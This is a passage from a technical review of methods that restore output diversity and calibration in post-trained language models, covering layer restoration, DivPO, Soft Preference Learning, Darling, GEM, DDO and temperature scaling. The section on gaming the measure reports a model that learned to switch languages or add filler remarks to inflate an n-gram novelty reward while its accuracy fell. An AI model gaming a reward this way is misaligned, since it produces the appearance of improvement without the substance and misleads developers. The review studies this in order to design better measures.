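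Zhang, Wang and Soh also restored the earliest and the latest layers to test whether any block of the same length would work. The table shows coverage on the open questions, with precision in brackets.

| Restored layers | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (99%) | 9% (100%) | 10% (99%) |
| Earliest | 20% (97%) | 8% (97%) | 9% (99%) |
| Latest | 27% (90%) | 21% (70%) | 23% (95%) |
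| Chosen by the proxy task | 46% (97%) | 23% (98%) | 31% (98%) |

Restoring the earliest layers barely increased diversity, while restoring the latest layers increased it but reduced precision more. This is good evidence that the position of the restored layers matters in Llama and Gemma.

The Qwen results can't be right as described. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, as *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) also reports, so the chosen block, layers 12–27, is the same as the last 16 layers. The "latest" and "chosen" models should therefore be the same model, yet one has a precision of 70% and the other 98%.

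The paper may misprint the chosen block, or one of the two models may also have taken its output head (the part that converts the last layer's result into token scores) from the base model. Until someone rebuilds both models, the Qwen results are weak evidence about whether position matters, and the recommended block for Qwen is unreliable.

### Does the collapse sit in particular layers?

Zhang, Wang and Soh conclude that diversity collapse appears to be localized to specific layers. Lin and colleagues gained the most from early layers, but the two findings may not conflict, because the studies had different targets. Lin and colleagues measured reward and task accuracy, which might benefit from better handling of words and grammar in the early layers. Diversity depends on how likely a model is to give each of several acceptable answers, and later layers may determine that.

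*Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits this explanation, although it targets reasoning rather than diversity. Its formula for each layer's coefficient keeps early layers closer to the base model and later layers closer to the fine-tuned one. But the first two studies differ in other ways too. Lin and colleagues averaged with an SFT model, whereas Zhang, Wang and Soh replaced layers with a base model's. The table above partly tests the explanation, because it gives precision and coverage for the same models. Restoring the earliest layers improved neither, which is slight evidence against the explanation, but precision was already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

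Sumita and colleagues tested depth more systematically. Using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, they combined the first i layers of an assistant with the remaining layers of its base model, for every possible i. Almost every merged model produced outputs that varied more in meaning than the assistant's. When they reversed the order, putting the base layers first, variety of meaning again moved towards the base model's level as the number of base layers grew.

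They think their results largely fit the idea that diversity of meaning depends more on the later layers. But if adding base layers helps whether one starts from the first layer or the last, the loss of diversity is probably spread over much of the network rather than confined to one block.

Their quality scores are harder to interpret because they gave every model plain prompts without a chat template. With these prompts, the Qwen assistant translated and summarized worse than its base model. Every Qwen merge beat the assistant, but that may only mean that the prompts badly hurt the assistant's performance. When they compared quality with diversity of meaning, the Qwen merges did no better than the base model sampled at a range of temperatures, but the Llama merges did clearly better than either of their parent models sampled at different temperatures.

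Layers also depend on each other, so the effect of swapping a block may not come from that block alone. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) compared five pairs of base models and assistants, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, at the first token on which each pair disagreed. Giving the base model the assistant's later layers (roughly the last 40%) raised the logit of the assistant's token relative to the base model's token by 0.76, which about doubles the odds. When the earlier layers already came from the assistant, the same swap raised it by 2.44, which multiplies the odds by about 11.

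Less than a third of the effect therefore survived without the assistant's own earlier layers. This suggests another explanation for the Llama result. Restoring layers 12–17 may increase diversity because the later layers no longer receive the input that post-training prepared them for, even if those later layers cause much of the loss of diversity. Zhou measured single tokens, not diversity, so this is only a possibility. How much the later layers depend on the earlier ones also varies with training. In a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, the later layers worked about as well with the base model's earlier layers as with the fine-tuned ones.

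Layers can also contribute to a change even when restoring them doesn't undo it. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) studied fine-tuned CLIP image models and tested the feed-forward weights, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. In one case, undoing the changes to these weights lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but those changes alone produced 98.9% of the gain from fine-tuning. Evidently, changes to other weights could produce much the same gain. Similarly, the earliest layers of a language model could contribute to the collapse even though restoring them has no effect, because the later layers may be able to sustain it by themselves.

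The proxy task is still useful for finding a block worth restoring, because it measures the effect of each swap directly and doesn't depend on where the collapse began.

### Restoring only some kinds of weights

Some researchers have restored only particular kinds of weights within layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) examines models that lose long-range recall after supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning. Query and key weights determine which parts of the text a model attends to. The paper argues that the training signal for these weights fades with distance, so fine-tuning shapes them mainly through nearby words. Its remedy, QK-Restore, copies back the query and key weights from before fine-tuning and keeps all the other changes.

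*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) found that different weights mattered, using a method that shrinks the noisy part of the changes fine-tuning made. In a Qwen3.5-4B model severely damaged by fine-tuning on Winogrande, a common-sense test, repairing only the feed-forward weights worked about as well as repairing all the weights, with GSM8K scores of 88–89%. Repairing only the attention weights, which include the query and key weights, left the score at 58.5%.

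The two papers don't conflict, because their methods repair different kinds of damage. Zhang, Wang and Soh suggest restoring parts of layers as a next step toward recovering diversity, but there is little reason to assume that the weights that matter for recall or arithmetic also narrow a model's answers.

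## Training experiments that protect diversity

Diversity-aware training tries to prevent the damage that weight averaging and layer restoration repair in a finished model, but it needs a new training run, which takes much longer. Zhang, Wang and Soh needed at most an hour on one GPU to choose which layers to restore, and they cite about three days for fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters.

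Most of these experiments start from a model that has already gone through some post-training, so they show how to avoid further losses but not how to keep everything the base model had.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

Developers often build preference pairs by sampling several answers to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and training the language model to prefer the best answer to the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed only the choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, repeats these steps for every prompt:

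1. Sample a pool of answers from the model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Form a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. A setting called ρ fixes the width of each group, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores.
4. Take the most unusual answer in the high group as the preferred one, and the most common answer in the low group as the rejected one.
5. Apply the DPO loss to that pair.

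An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool of answers, or if another language model labels it unusual.

| Answer | Reward | Model's probability | Group at ρ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 30% | high |
| Coffee | 9 | 20% | high |
| Ginger beer | 8 | 2% | high |
| Tap water | 4 | 15% | neither |
| "Something cold" | 2 | 25% | low |
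| Seawater | 0 | 1% | low |

Ordinary DPO would use tea as the preferred answer and seawater as the rejected one. That makes the most common answer even more common and discourages an answer the model hardly ever gives. DivPO instead uses ginger beer as the preferred answer and "something cold" as the rejected one. At ρ = 10%, only tea and coffee are in the high group, so coffee becomes the preferred answer. At ρ = 0, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

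The ideal solution to the usual objective keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as in the reference model. DivPO addresses this gap with preference pairs that favor the rare answers among them.

### Personas and stories

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person and give their first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Before the new training, it named more than 10% of these people Astrid. The reward was 1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0 otherwise. Since all valid answers scored the same, the team paired the rarest with the most common. They also paired valid answers with invalid ones to keep the model using the format.

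The table shows results for 10,000 answers per model. "Different values" is the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three categories. Online training draws new answers from the current model at every step instead of using a fixed set. The DivPO runs in the table use word frequency to identify unusual answers.

| Model | Different values | Valid answers |
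|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Lanchantin and colleagues report a 45.6% gain over online DPO, meaning 45.6 percentage points. Online DivPO gave more than six times as many different values as online DPO, and a separate reward model scored its answers slightly higher (0.141 against 0.139). The original assistant's 24.1% overstates its diversity because fewer than half its answers counted, and smaller samples contain proportionally fewer repeats. It produced about 1,100 different values per attribute, against about 5,400 for online DivPO.

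These are very large gains, but on an easy target. The training rewarded rare names, cities and occupations, and the test counted them.

In the second experiment, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ set to 30% and low probability used to identify unusual answers, the DivPO model produced 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model and scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words and 16 from the DivPO model contained 58, with the same average score.

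The researchers then gave each set of five words to the original Llama assistant, which wrote a one-paragraph story from it.

| Source of the five words | Quality score | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.1609 | 766 |
| DPO | 0.1638 | 708 |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 0.1638 | 709 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 0.1625 | 737 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 0.1600 | 814 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 0.1528 | 921 |

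When quality matches DPO's, the gain in diversity almost disappears. With ρ at 30%, the stories contain 15% more distinct words and lose 2.3% in quality. That is still a reasonable trade for creative writing, but the diversity gain is far below the 74.6% in the keyword test. Counting words also can't show whether the plots differ.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the objective instead of the pairs. They start from the observation that the KL penalty does two jobs at once:

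KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log π(y) − Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first sum is the negative of the model's entropy, so penalizing it encourages varied answers. The second part grows when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. In ordinary RLHF both have the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives them separate weights, here called a for entropy and b for the reference:

maximize Σ π(y) r(y) − a Σ π(y) log π(y) + b Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

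To find the best π, collect the terms and take out a factor of a:

a Σ π(y) { log[ π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a) ] − log π(y) }

Let Z be the sum of the expression in square brackets over all answers. Dividing by Z turns that expression into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a) / Z

The objective is then −a · KL(π ‖ π*) + a log Z. The second term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. (The paper's proof has sign errors, but its final formula is the same.) Setting a = b gives the usual solution.

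The weight a controls how strongly differences in reward become differences in probability. The ratio b/a controls how much the reference model's probabilities count. The drink example from the theory of the KL penalty shows why it helps to set the two separately. The reference model answers "tea" 40% of the time, and 62% of people prefer tea.

| a | b | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 91% |
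| 0.4 | 0.1 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 52% |

A single weight of 0.1 exaggerates the majority's preference, and a single weight of 1 keeps too much of the reference model's bias. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the model comes close to people's actual preferences, even when the reference model strongly favors one answer. For example, if the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and nine in ten people prefer that answer, the trained model gives it 85% of the time, compared with 8% when both weights are 1.

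As with DPO, no separate reward model is necessary. The loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is

−log σ( a log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − b log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] )

If b stays fixed, raising a is like raising the sampling temperature, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. An ordinary high temperature makes each token a little more random, and in a long answer one bad token can ruin everything after it. Slocum and colleagues show a two-sentence story from a DPO model at temperature 1.4 that turns into fragments of code halfway through. Raising the temperature over whole answers keeps them in the same order of probability, so the best answer stays the most likely.

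### Chat, mathematics and calibration

For the chat experiments, the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with b at 0.1 and a between 0.1 and 1.1. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired three measures of diversity with three of quality, for nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with an ordinary temperature in all nine. It beat every sampling method, including min-p, in six, so part of its advantage disappears against a good sampler.

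Quality falls as *a* rises, possibly in part because the preference data is noisy. Raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably error, so a model that matched their proportions exactly would copy their mistakes. The researchers found that intermediate values of *a* worked best.

A second set of experiments used a Mistral-7B model after SFT and measured how many mathematics problems it solved within 128 tries. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, which another Mistral assistant needed more than 64 tries to solve, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO at a raised temperature. It matched DPO's 128-try result in 84 tries.

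The advantage depends on taking many tries. Suppose extra variety raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 2% per try but lowers the chance on an easy one from 50% to 40%. A user who takes one answer is worse off on average. With 128 tries, the model still almost certainly solves the easy problem, while its chance of solving the hard one rises from 72% to 92%.

Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO had made the SFT model more overconfident. Raising a brought the expected calibration error below the SFT model's, with similar accuracy, so the recovered share on this measure was over 100%. But the answers were single letters, and Soft Preference Learning has much the same effect on a one-token answer as adjusting the temperature, so a correction after training might work as well with far less effort.

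### Rewarding quality and diversity together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, add diversity to the reward in reinforcement learning. Their method, Darling, builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Darling also runs a classifier that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it, and its new reward is

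reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a model writes four jokes. Two use the same pun and score 0.9 each for quality. The third and fourth are each different from all the others and score 0.8 and 0.2. Under ordinary GRPO the average is 0.7, so training pushes the duplicates up by 0.2 each and the third joke by only 0.1. Darling multiplies each joke's quality by the fraction of the other jokes it differs from. Each duplicate differs from two of the other three, so its reward falls to 0.6, and the average falls to 0.55. The third joke now gets a push of 0.25 and the duplicates get 0.05 each. The fourth joke gains nothing from being original, because its score is multiplied by 1 and stays at 0.2.

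The researchers trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 real user prompts. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for response length. The last column gives the number of meaningfully different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| with GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| with DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
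| with Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| with Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

GRPO improved the 8B model's answers but removed 61% of its diversity, while Darling improved the answers more without reducing diversity. At both model sizes, Darling also produced better and more diverse answers than GRPO across a range of sampling temperatures.

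Part of Darling's advantage in quality comes from omitting a step in standard GRPO that is unrelated to diversity. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which magnifies noise when the answers are about equally good. When the team also removed this step from GRPO, the 8B model's win rate rose to 52.6%, and Darling's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.6. On creative-writing prompts from another benchmark, the two were then almost level, at 68.8% and 68.1%. The evidence for the diversity gain is stronger, because GRPO without the step still produced only 2.28 different answers.

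Darling also worked on competition mathematics, where training started from actual base models. Across four tests, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average pass@1 from 14.3% to 23.4%, and Darling raised it to 26.9%. Average pass@128 rose from 50.2% to 53.4% with GRPO and to 61.0% with Darling. On the hardest test, GRPO lowered pass@128 slightly, from 27.1% to 26.7%, while Darling raised it to 39.2%. With the 14B model, Darling beat GRPO by 1.9 points at pass@1 and 10.2 points at pass@128.

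### Protecting diversity during supervised fine-tuning

None of these methods prevents the loss of diversity during SFT, the stage that accounted for most of the collapse in Olmo 3's Think models. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute this loss to cross-entropy, the standard training objective. Cross-entropy raises the probability of each token in the training text at the expense of every other token, however likely the correct token already is. This reduces diversity more in SFT than in pre-training because SFT data covers so few of the possible answers.

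Their replacement, GEM, takes probability mainly from the strongest wrong candidates. If f is the model's current distribution over tokens, cross-entropy lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to f. GEM lowers it in proportion to

q(token) ∝ f(token)^(1/s)

where s is a setting between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the method is ordinary cross-entropy. Near 0, it takes probability only from the top wrong token and stops once the right token is in the lead.

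Suppose the training text says "I like coffee", and after "I like" the model gives tea a probability of 40%, juice 30%, coffee 20% and milk 10%. Cross-entropy lowers the scores for tea, juice and milk by amounts proportional to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. With GEM at s = 0.7, the setting used in the experiments, these figures are about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06, so milk, the least likely word, loses less than it does under cross-entropy. Once coffee reaches 90%, the figures for the other words total about 0.04 with GEM, compared with 0.10 with cross-entropy.

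The ideal model's distribution is a flatter version of the training data's. If a sentence in the data continues one way 90% of the time and another way 10%, the ideal model at s = 0.7 produces those continuations about 82% and 18% of the time. GEM takes about as much memory and time as ordinary SFT because it computes q directly from the model's own probabilities.

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and with cross-entropy. The entropy of its output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, a programming test, the two versions scored almost the same when given one attempt per problem (pass@1), with 32.6% for GEM and 32.7% for cross-entropy. When given 100 attempts, the GEM model solved 82.5% of problems at least once (pass@100), compared with 75.5% for the cross-entropy model. The GEM model could also match the cross-entropy model's best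 score with about half as many samples.

GEM also reduced the alignment tax in its original sense. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with cross-entropy and by 0.3 points with GEM. GEM therefore avoided roughly 80% of the loss, though the percentage is imprecise because the loss was small. GEM also kept the model's weights closer to the base model's, which weight averaging does after training.

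*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that cross-entropy makes a model concentrate on the few responses in a small dataset. It proposes a compound loss that lets developers adjust the balance between competing goals.

### Agents with more than one way to succeed

For an agent, which carries out a task in several steps, diversity means having several ways to succeed. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying a laptop charger online. An agent that always goes through one brand's page fails if that page is blocked.

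The method first collects data by taking a successful attempt, returning to a decision partway through, and getting other actions from a much larger expert model. The expert plays each action out to the end, which produces a set of alternatives from the same situation, each marked as a success or a failure.

The second part is the objective. Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) treats a success and a failure as an ordinary DPO pair. For two successes it sets a target ratio instead of naming a winner:

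q(j) ∝ π_ref(j)^α

With α = 1, successful actions keep the proportions they have in the reference model, and with α = 0 they all become equally likely. The experiments use α = 0.5, so a successful action that is four times as likely as another in the reference model is twice as likely in the target.

The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on two puzzle games and a simulated shop, using a 122-billion-parameter model as the expert. "Strategies" is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts, counting action sequences that differ only superficially as one strategy.

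| Model | Success | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24% | 0.13 |
| After SFT | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO, by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

The last column rises partly because DDO succeeds more often. Dividing it by the success rate gives roughly 0.55 strategies per success after SFT, 0.46 with DPO and 0.53 with DDO. By this estimate, DDO mostly prevents the narrowing that DPO causes, and its broader coverage comes from succeeding more often.

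DPO did not match DDO even at a higher temperature. At temperature 1.5, DPO reached 0.39 strategies per attempt, almost the same as DDO, but succeeded only 67% of the time. The extra data alone was not enough either. When the team trained the model only to imitate the successful actions, for the same number of steps, it succeeded 64% of the time on the two games, compared with 96% for DDO.

Ko and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful. They took successful attempts at one game, replaced one action with a different valid one, and let the model carry on. The model trained with DDO recovered 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the one trained with DPO. The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out many real tasks.

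### How the methods compare

Two of these studies compare their own method with DivPO, and both methods, Darling and DDO, beat it. In the Darling experiments, DivPO kept much more diversity than GRPO but gave weaker answers, a loss of quality that Darling avoided. In the agent experiments, DivPO hardly changed the number of strategies, perhaps because its pool contained only the few actions available from one situation. Both tests were run by teams with a rival method, and Ko and colleagues had to adapt DivPO to a task it was not designed for.

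GEM has the clearest result at matched quality, because its single answers were as good as those from standard training while its repeated samples solved more problems. It also works at a different stage from the others, so a developer could use GEM for SFT and then Darling or Soft Preference Learning. Nobody seems to have tested that combination. Soft Preference Learning is the hardest to rank, because its study reports the chat results as curves and doesn't compare the method with DivPO or Darling.

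### Can a model game the measure?

A model trained to be diverse may learn to vary its wording without varying its meaning. The two can move in opposite directions, as Karouzos and colleagues found when post-training made Olmo 3's stories more varied in wording but less varied in meaning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues saw a model exploit such a measure when they replaced Darling's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On competition mathematics, the 4B model learned to raise this count by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below that of ordinary GRPO. On general prompts, its win rate with the judge model was about the same as Darling's, but it gave only 3.59 different answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 for Darling, a difference that the win rate alone would not have shown.

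DivPO has a similar weakness when it uses probability to find unusual answers, because an odd phrasing of a common idea also has a low probability. This matters little for a first name or a list of five words, but it could matter a lot for an essay.

The usual solution is to measure differences in meaning, as Darling does. That helps, though a trained classifier makes mistakes that a model could learn to exploit. Darling's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one in NoveltyBench, so the benchmark measures something close to what Darling trains the model to do. The gains in mathematics are better evidence, because a program checks the answers.

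In one of the paper's examples, the model gives more varied suggestions after Darling training but ignores half of the request. A user asks for a single shop to visit for a leather wallet and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. The original 70B assistant answers "Amazon" four times. After Darling training, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification.

Checking outcomes is a stronger defense where it is possible. An agent can't pass DDO's recovery test by rewording its actions.

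### Is it the base model's variety?

Even when a trained model shows real variety, that variety may not be what post-training removed. In DDO, the clearest case, the base model had the fewest successful strategies of any model, and many of the new ones came from the expert. Darling's 4B mathematics model solved more problems in 128 tries than its base model, so its training did more than restore what the base model could do.

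In Soft Preference Learning's formula, raising a while b stays fixed moves the trained model towards giving every answer equal probability, whereas mixing its logits with the reference model's moves its answers back towards the reference. In the drink example, mixing eventually returns tea to 40%, but raising a takes it to 50%. If the reference model had learned a realistic spread of answers from pre-training, raising a far enough would erase it.

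For many uses this doesn't matter. Someone who wants ten story ideas or several ways to prove a theorem needs answers that are good and different from each other, wherever they come from. Some of the base model's variety was also error.

Realistic frequencies matter when the proportions themselves carry information, as when a researcher simulates a survey or reads a model's uncertainty from how often its samples disagree. DivPO's more even spread of names is better for inventing characters but doesn't estimate how common the names are. A useful test would compare a trained model's answer frequencies with the base model's, or with those in pre-training text. The main experiments in these studies count different answers but don't check their frequencies. GEM has the best indirect evidence of preserving what the base model already had, since it started from a base model, lost little accuracy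 and changed the weights less.

### The missing comparison with weight averaging

No known study directly compares these methods with weight averaging. Zhang, Wang and Soh left out training-based methods because those need retraining and access to the training data. Sumita and colleagues compared their layer merges only with temperature sampling, but they suggest that merging and diversity-aware training could work together.

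Judging roughly from the published scores, a weight average of the 8B Llama assistant and its GRPO version would probably not match Darling. The assistant has a 31.9% win rate and 5.28 different answers, and the GRPO version has 48.7% and 2.08. Darling beat both models on both measures, so an average would have to do the same to match it. Some merges have beaten both of their source models on accuracy, but it would be surprising for one to do so on quality and diversity together. DDO also beat both its starting model and the DPO version on success and on strategies.

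DivPO's lead on full stories is much less certain. If averaging the weights of the original assistant and the DPO model traded quality for diversity in proportion, the averaged model would produce about 734 different words at a quality score of 0.1625. DivPO produced 737 at that score, after a separate training run. Averaging might be just as good at that level of quality, though DivPO can also produce much more varied stories than the original assistant.

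Each of these teams already had a starting model and a conventionally trained one, so without any more training they could have averaged the two models' weights at several values of λ and tested the results in the same way.

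## Correcting confidence after training

Recalibration in its simplest form changes only the confidence read from a model's output, whereas weight averaging and diversity-aware training change how the model answers. It therefore can't make an assistant worse at following instructions. It works well on multiple-choice questions if the correction is fitted on similar questions, and it is probably a better choice than averaging for someone who needs only calibration. It doesn't make answers more diverse, though, and newer models that reason at length and state their confidence in words need different methods.

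### Temperature scaling

A model gives each answer option k a score z_k (its logit). Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before converting the scores to probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a question has two options and the first scores 4 higher. At T = 1 the model gives it a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores by T = 2.5 shrinks the gap to 1.6 and the probability to 83%. The first option still has the higher score, so the answer is the same. *SupportCal* (2026) states that dividing the scores by any positive number keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy can't change.

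The usual way to find the temperature T requires questions with known answers. As *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes, it picks the T that minimizes the sum of −log p(correct answer). A question adds 4.6 to this sum if the model gave the correct option a probability of 1%, but only 0.9 if the probability was 40%. Because confident errors add the most, an overconfident model gets a T above 1.

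Dividing all score gaps by a single temperature can correct a model's average confidence without correcting its confidence on each question. In the theory of the KL penalty, post-training adds to the score gaps, whereas temperature scaling divides them. Suppose a well-calibrated base model has a gap of 0.4 on hard two-option questions and 2 on easy ones, and answers 60% and 88% of them correctly. Post-training adds 5 to both gaps, so the assistant is more than 99% confident on every question. Dividing by T = 6 lowers its confidence to 71% on the hard questions and 76% on the easy ones.

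With equal numbers of hard and easy questions, the average confidence after temperature scaling matches the average accuracy of 74%. The confidences for hard and easy questions also fall into the same bin of an ordinary ten-bin ECE, so the ECE is close to zero. But users can no longer use the model's confidence to tell hard questions from easy ones, as they could with the base model. A low ECE after temperature scaling is therefore weaker evidence of recovery than it looks.

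### One temperature for every task

Early results with language models were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters and added a quick experiment on an assistant trained with RLHF. The assistant looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

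The best temperature varies by task. He and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to Llama-2-Chat 70B for each of seven tasks, which ranged from 1.25 for OpenBookQA (elementary science) to 3.62 for CivilComments (spotting toxic comments). A score gap of 4 gives 96% confidence at the first temperature and 75% at the second. Still, a single temperature of 2.5 was a strong baseline, because nearly all the errors were toward overconfidence.

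### Fitting the temperature to the base model

He and colleagues wanted a method that would work with only five example questions per task. The standard fit is unreliable with so few. If the model happens to get all five right, the best-fitting temperature is as close to zero as possible, which makes the model completely confident. Their alternative compares the assistant with its base model instead of with the correct answers:

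minimize over T: Σ_i KL( p_base(· | x_i) ‖ p_T(· | x_i) )

Here p_T is the assistant's distribution over the options after division by T. The fit makes the assistant about as confident as the base model, on the assumption that the base model was well calibrated.

The five questions can be arranged in 120 orders, and each order makes one prompt. The prompt shows the first four questions with their answers, and both models then answer the fifth. The loss never uses the correct answer to the fifth question, but the method still needs labels for the four answered examples.

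It was the only method tested that improved on the uncorrected Llama-2-Chat 70B in all seven tasks. The paper lists the ECE for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, and the table gives their average.

| Correction | Average ECE over 57 subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.174 |
| Temperature fitted to five known answers | 0.150 |
| T = 2.5 throughout | 0.112 |
| Temperature fitted to the base model | 0.096 |

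The base-model fit beat the fixed temperature in 36 subjects and lost in 21, so its advantage is modest. In eight subjects it was worse than no correction, and in high school biology it raised the ECE from 0.086 to 0.190. Five questions are evidently too few for some subjects, even with the base model as a guide.

Copying the base model's confidence also introduces error when post-training has made the model more accurate. Gemma-3-12B gained about 9 points of accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, so an assistant with the base model's average confidence would be underconfident by about 9 points. That is still far better than the post-trained model's actual ECE of 0.325.

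*BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model's confidence directly instead of rescaling the assistant's. In the example with hard and easy questions, this would keep the difference between 60% and 88% that a single temperature lost. One version, BaseCal-Proj, trains a layer to approximate the base model's internal activations from the assistant's, so the base model doesn't have to run on each new question. The training requires questions but no answers. Across five datasets, three assistants and two measures, BaseCal beat the other label-free methods in 29 of 30 settings. On TriviaQA and MMLU, it was about as good as a temperature fitted to known answers.

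### A temperature for every token

Another way to get around the limits of a single temperature is to let it vary. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added one transformer layer that uses the model's last hidden state to predict a temperature for each token. All the candidates for a token share that temperature, so their ranking stays the same.

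The layer was trained on general instruction data. The loss rewards a higher probability for the model's top token when that token is correct, and otherwise pulls the distribution towards equal probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A setting called α controls how much the second case counts. Ordinary cross-entropy worked less well, possibly because it can make the model more confident even when its top token is wrong.

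Each cell in the table gives the ECE without correction, with one temperature, and with a temperature per token.

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |

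The per-token temperature did better in all nine comparisons, by a wide margin in most. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA require free-form answers, so the method isn't limited to multiple-choice letters.

The comparison favors the method more than it should, for two reasons. First, Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature on the same instruction data, where most tokens are easy words that have little to do with facts, so it was a weak baseline for these tests. Second, they used known answers from the test benchmarks to help choose α, which sets how far the method lowers confidence. On MMLU, the ECE fell steadily from 0.197 at α = 0.1 to 0.113 at α = 0.6, but they chose 0.5 partly because higher values did worse on TriviaQA.

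### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, change the model's weights instead of correcting its output. Several of them had earlier described preference collapse, and they argue that the same process causes overconfidence in multiple-choice questions, because a model that has learned to put all its probability on the preferred answer also puts it all on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

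Their theory describes when a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. It uses as a threshold the accuracy of a target model, which is the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are in the "calibratable" regime, where they can in principle reach zero ECE and keep their accuracy. Models above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime, where they must have some calibration error if they keep their accuracy. In both regimes, the theory limits a reasonably trained model's ECE to at most twice the difference between its accuracy and the threshold. If the target model has 60% accuracy, a model with 50% accuracy could have an ECE from 0 to 0.20, and a model with 70% accuracy could have an ECE above 0 and up to 0.20.

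The threshold probably isn't a hard limit, since any model that beats chance can reach an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where the threshold lies for a given network. The distinction is more useful for describing how a little fine-tuning can improve calibration, while a lot tends to make the model overconfident again.

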